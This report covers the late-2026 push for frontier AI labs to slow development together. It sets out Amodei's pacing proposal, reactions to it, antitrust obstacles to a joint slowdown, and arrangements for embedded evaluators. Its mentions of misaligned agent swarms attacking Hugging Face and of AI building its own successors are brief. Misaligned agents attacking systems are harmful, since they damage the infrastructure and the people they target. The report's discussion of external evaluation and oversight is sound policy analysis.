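The race to the top also seems to work better for practices that require little sacrifice. Admitting evaluators takes time and exposes secrets, but the lab can keep training. Restraint has spread less. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, had endorsed a version of Amodei's call to slow down.

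Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing on both capability and safety. Building more powerful AI pushes other labs to do the same, and he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low to make up for that. He also points to Amodei's admission that a lab can raise other labs' standards without being in first place. If so, the goal of raising standards gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the frontier but a weaker reason to advance it.

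METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi. At double speed, a year with a complete six-week stop would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, so the stop would cancel only a small part of the acceleration.

### Calls to slow down together

A lab that delays alone may fall behind its rivals, so employees and executives have also asked for a joint slowdown. AI company employees called for one in an open letter in July 2026. Siddiqui reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach.

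Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the most detailed proposal on 12 September. He called for action because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He wanted labs to admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek agreements with China. He was asking labs to take longer over safety, not to stop training. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

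Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. President Donald Trump rejected it, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that he called the fear of AI a "hoax". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

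Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei on economic grounds. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because people won't buy a dangerous product and a lab that sells one will fall behind. This is persuasive for faults that hurt the customer, but much less so for dangers to other people or for an accident during training, before there is anything to buy.

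Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that binds all labs could preserve the leader's position. This concern applies better to Amodei's call for joint limits than to Anthropic's own delay, which gives rivals time to catch up.

Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express contrasts AI with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From the outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions. Evaluators embedded in a lab could tell the difference, but only if the lab let them in.

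On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to have internal controls and to use outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the main cloud partners, did not sign.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors either under the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits against the harm to competition, or as illegal "per se", whatever its benefits. Most agreements to restrict output are in the per se category. A promise by several labs to delay their models could look like a restriction of output, even if safety is the motive.

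*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, a dangerous result in one lab's tests leads other labs to stop similar work too.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
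| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to stop when any of them has a model that fails | High, because a court may apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, which tells the others when a model fails | Uncertain, though independent tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for labs that comply |

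Labs therefore face the least legal risk when they act alone, but in most economic models this is also the least effective way to slow a race. A binding contract between labs would address the fear of being the only one to stop, but it carries the most legal risk. Felstead thinks even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it might have breached the Act, because the rival would have had to agree to the help.

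Lawyers disagree about how a court would see an agreement between labs to slow down. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that existing doctrine protects such agreements. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs harmed their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and presented delayed releases as a consequence.

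Shared safety rules can also discourage companies from doing more than the rules require. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Labs that agreed on a safety standard and promised not to exceed it could face a similar charge.

Nine days after Amodei's essay, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow development and may have harmed paid subscribers. Public support for the same proposal does not prove an agreement, but even a weak claim gives lawyers a reason to keep executives apart.

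### Exemptions and other legal routes

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who called the bid "moat-digging", fears that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that start-ups could not afford the rules Amodei wants.

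Former officials who disagree with Ferguson on much else also see no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. That may be true of sharing test methods or warnings about attacks, but his statement is less reassuring for labs that want to agree on when to train or release a model.

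There are narrower options:

- **A business review.** Labs can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge it. The head of its antitrust division has offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.
- **New guidance.** In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement could cover AI safety data, but the 2014 version does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates.
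- **Existing research law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* considers that protection only partial for a slowdown.
- **Mandatory limits.** If Congress or a regulator ordered labs to wait, they would not need to make an agreement with one another.

It was still unsettled in mid-November whether labs slowing releases together was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put that question to its contributors.

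### What the labs have carried out

Anthropic began admitting embedded evaluators on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

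These terms matter because of an earlier arrangement between Anthropic and METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. One of Anthropic's founders said, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that the study was separate from the embedded work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. *The American Conservative* doubts their independence. It reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and that another, METR, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR's unflattering findings suggest that this connection has not made it timid, but a contract as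 large as Accenture's is a reasonable cause for concern.

OpenAI's assessors have less access than Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the assessors' work as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He finds that Anthropic also falls short of giving assessors full employee-like access, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

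The labs are not known to have agreed on a joint limit to the speed of development, but on 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published proposals for one. OpenAI wants labs to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, which might be defined using "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. It argues that shared standards would stop careful labs from losing out to others. Amodei's proposals include a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new frontier models.

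The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude will go through six more generations once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would come close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September, if Congress adopts them and labs don't make up the time by using their older models.
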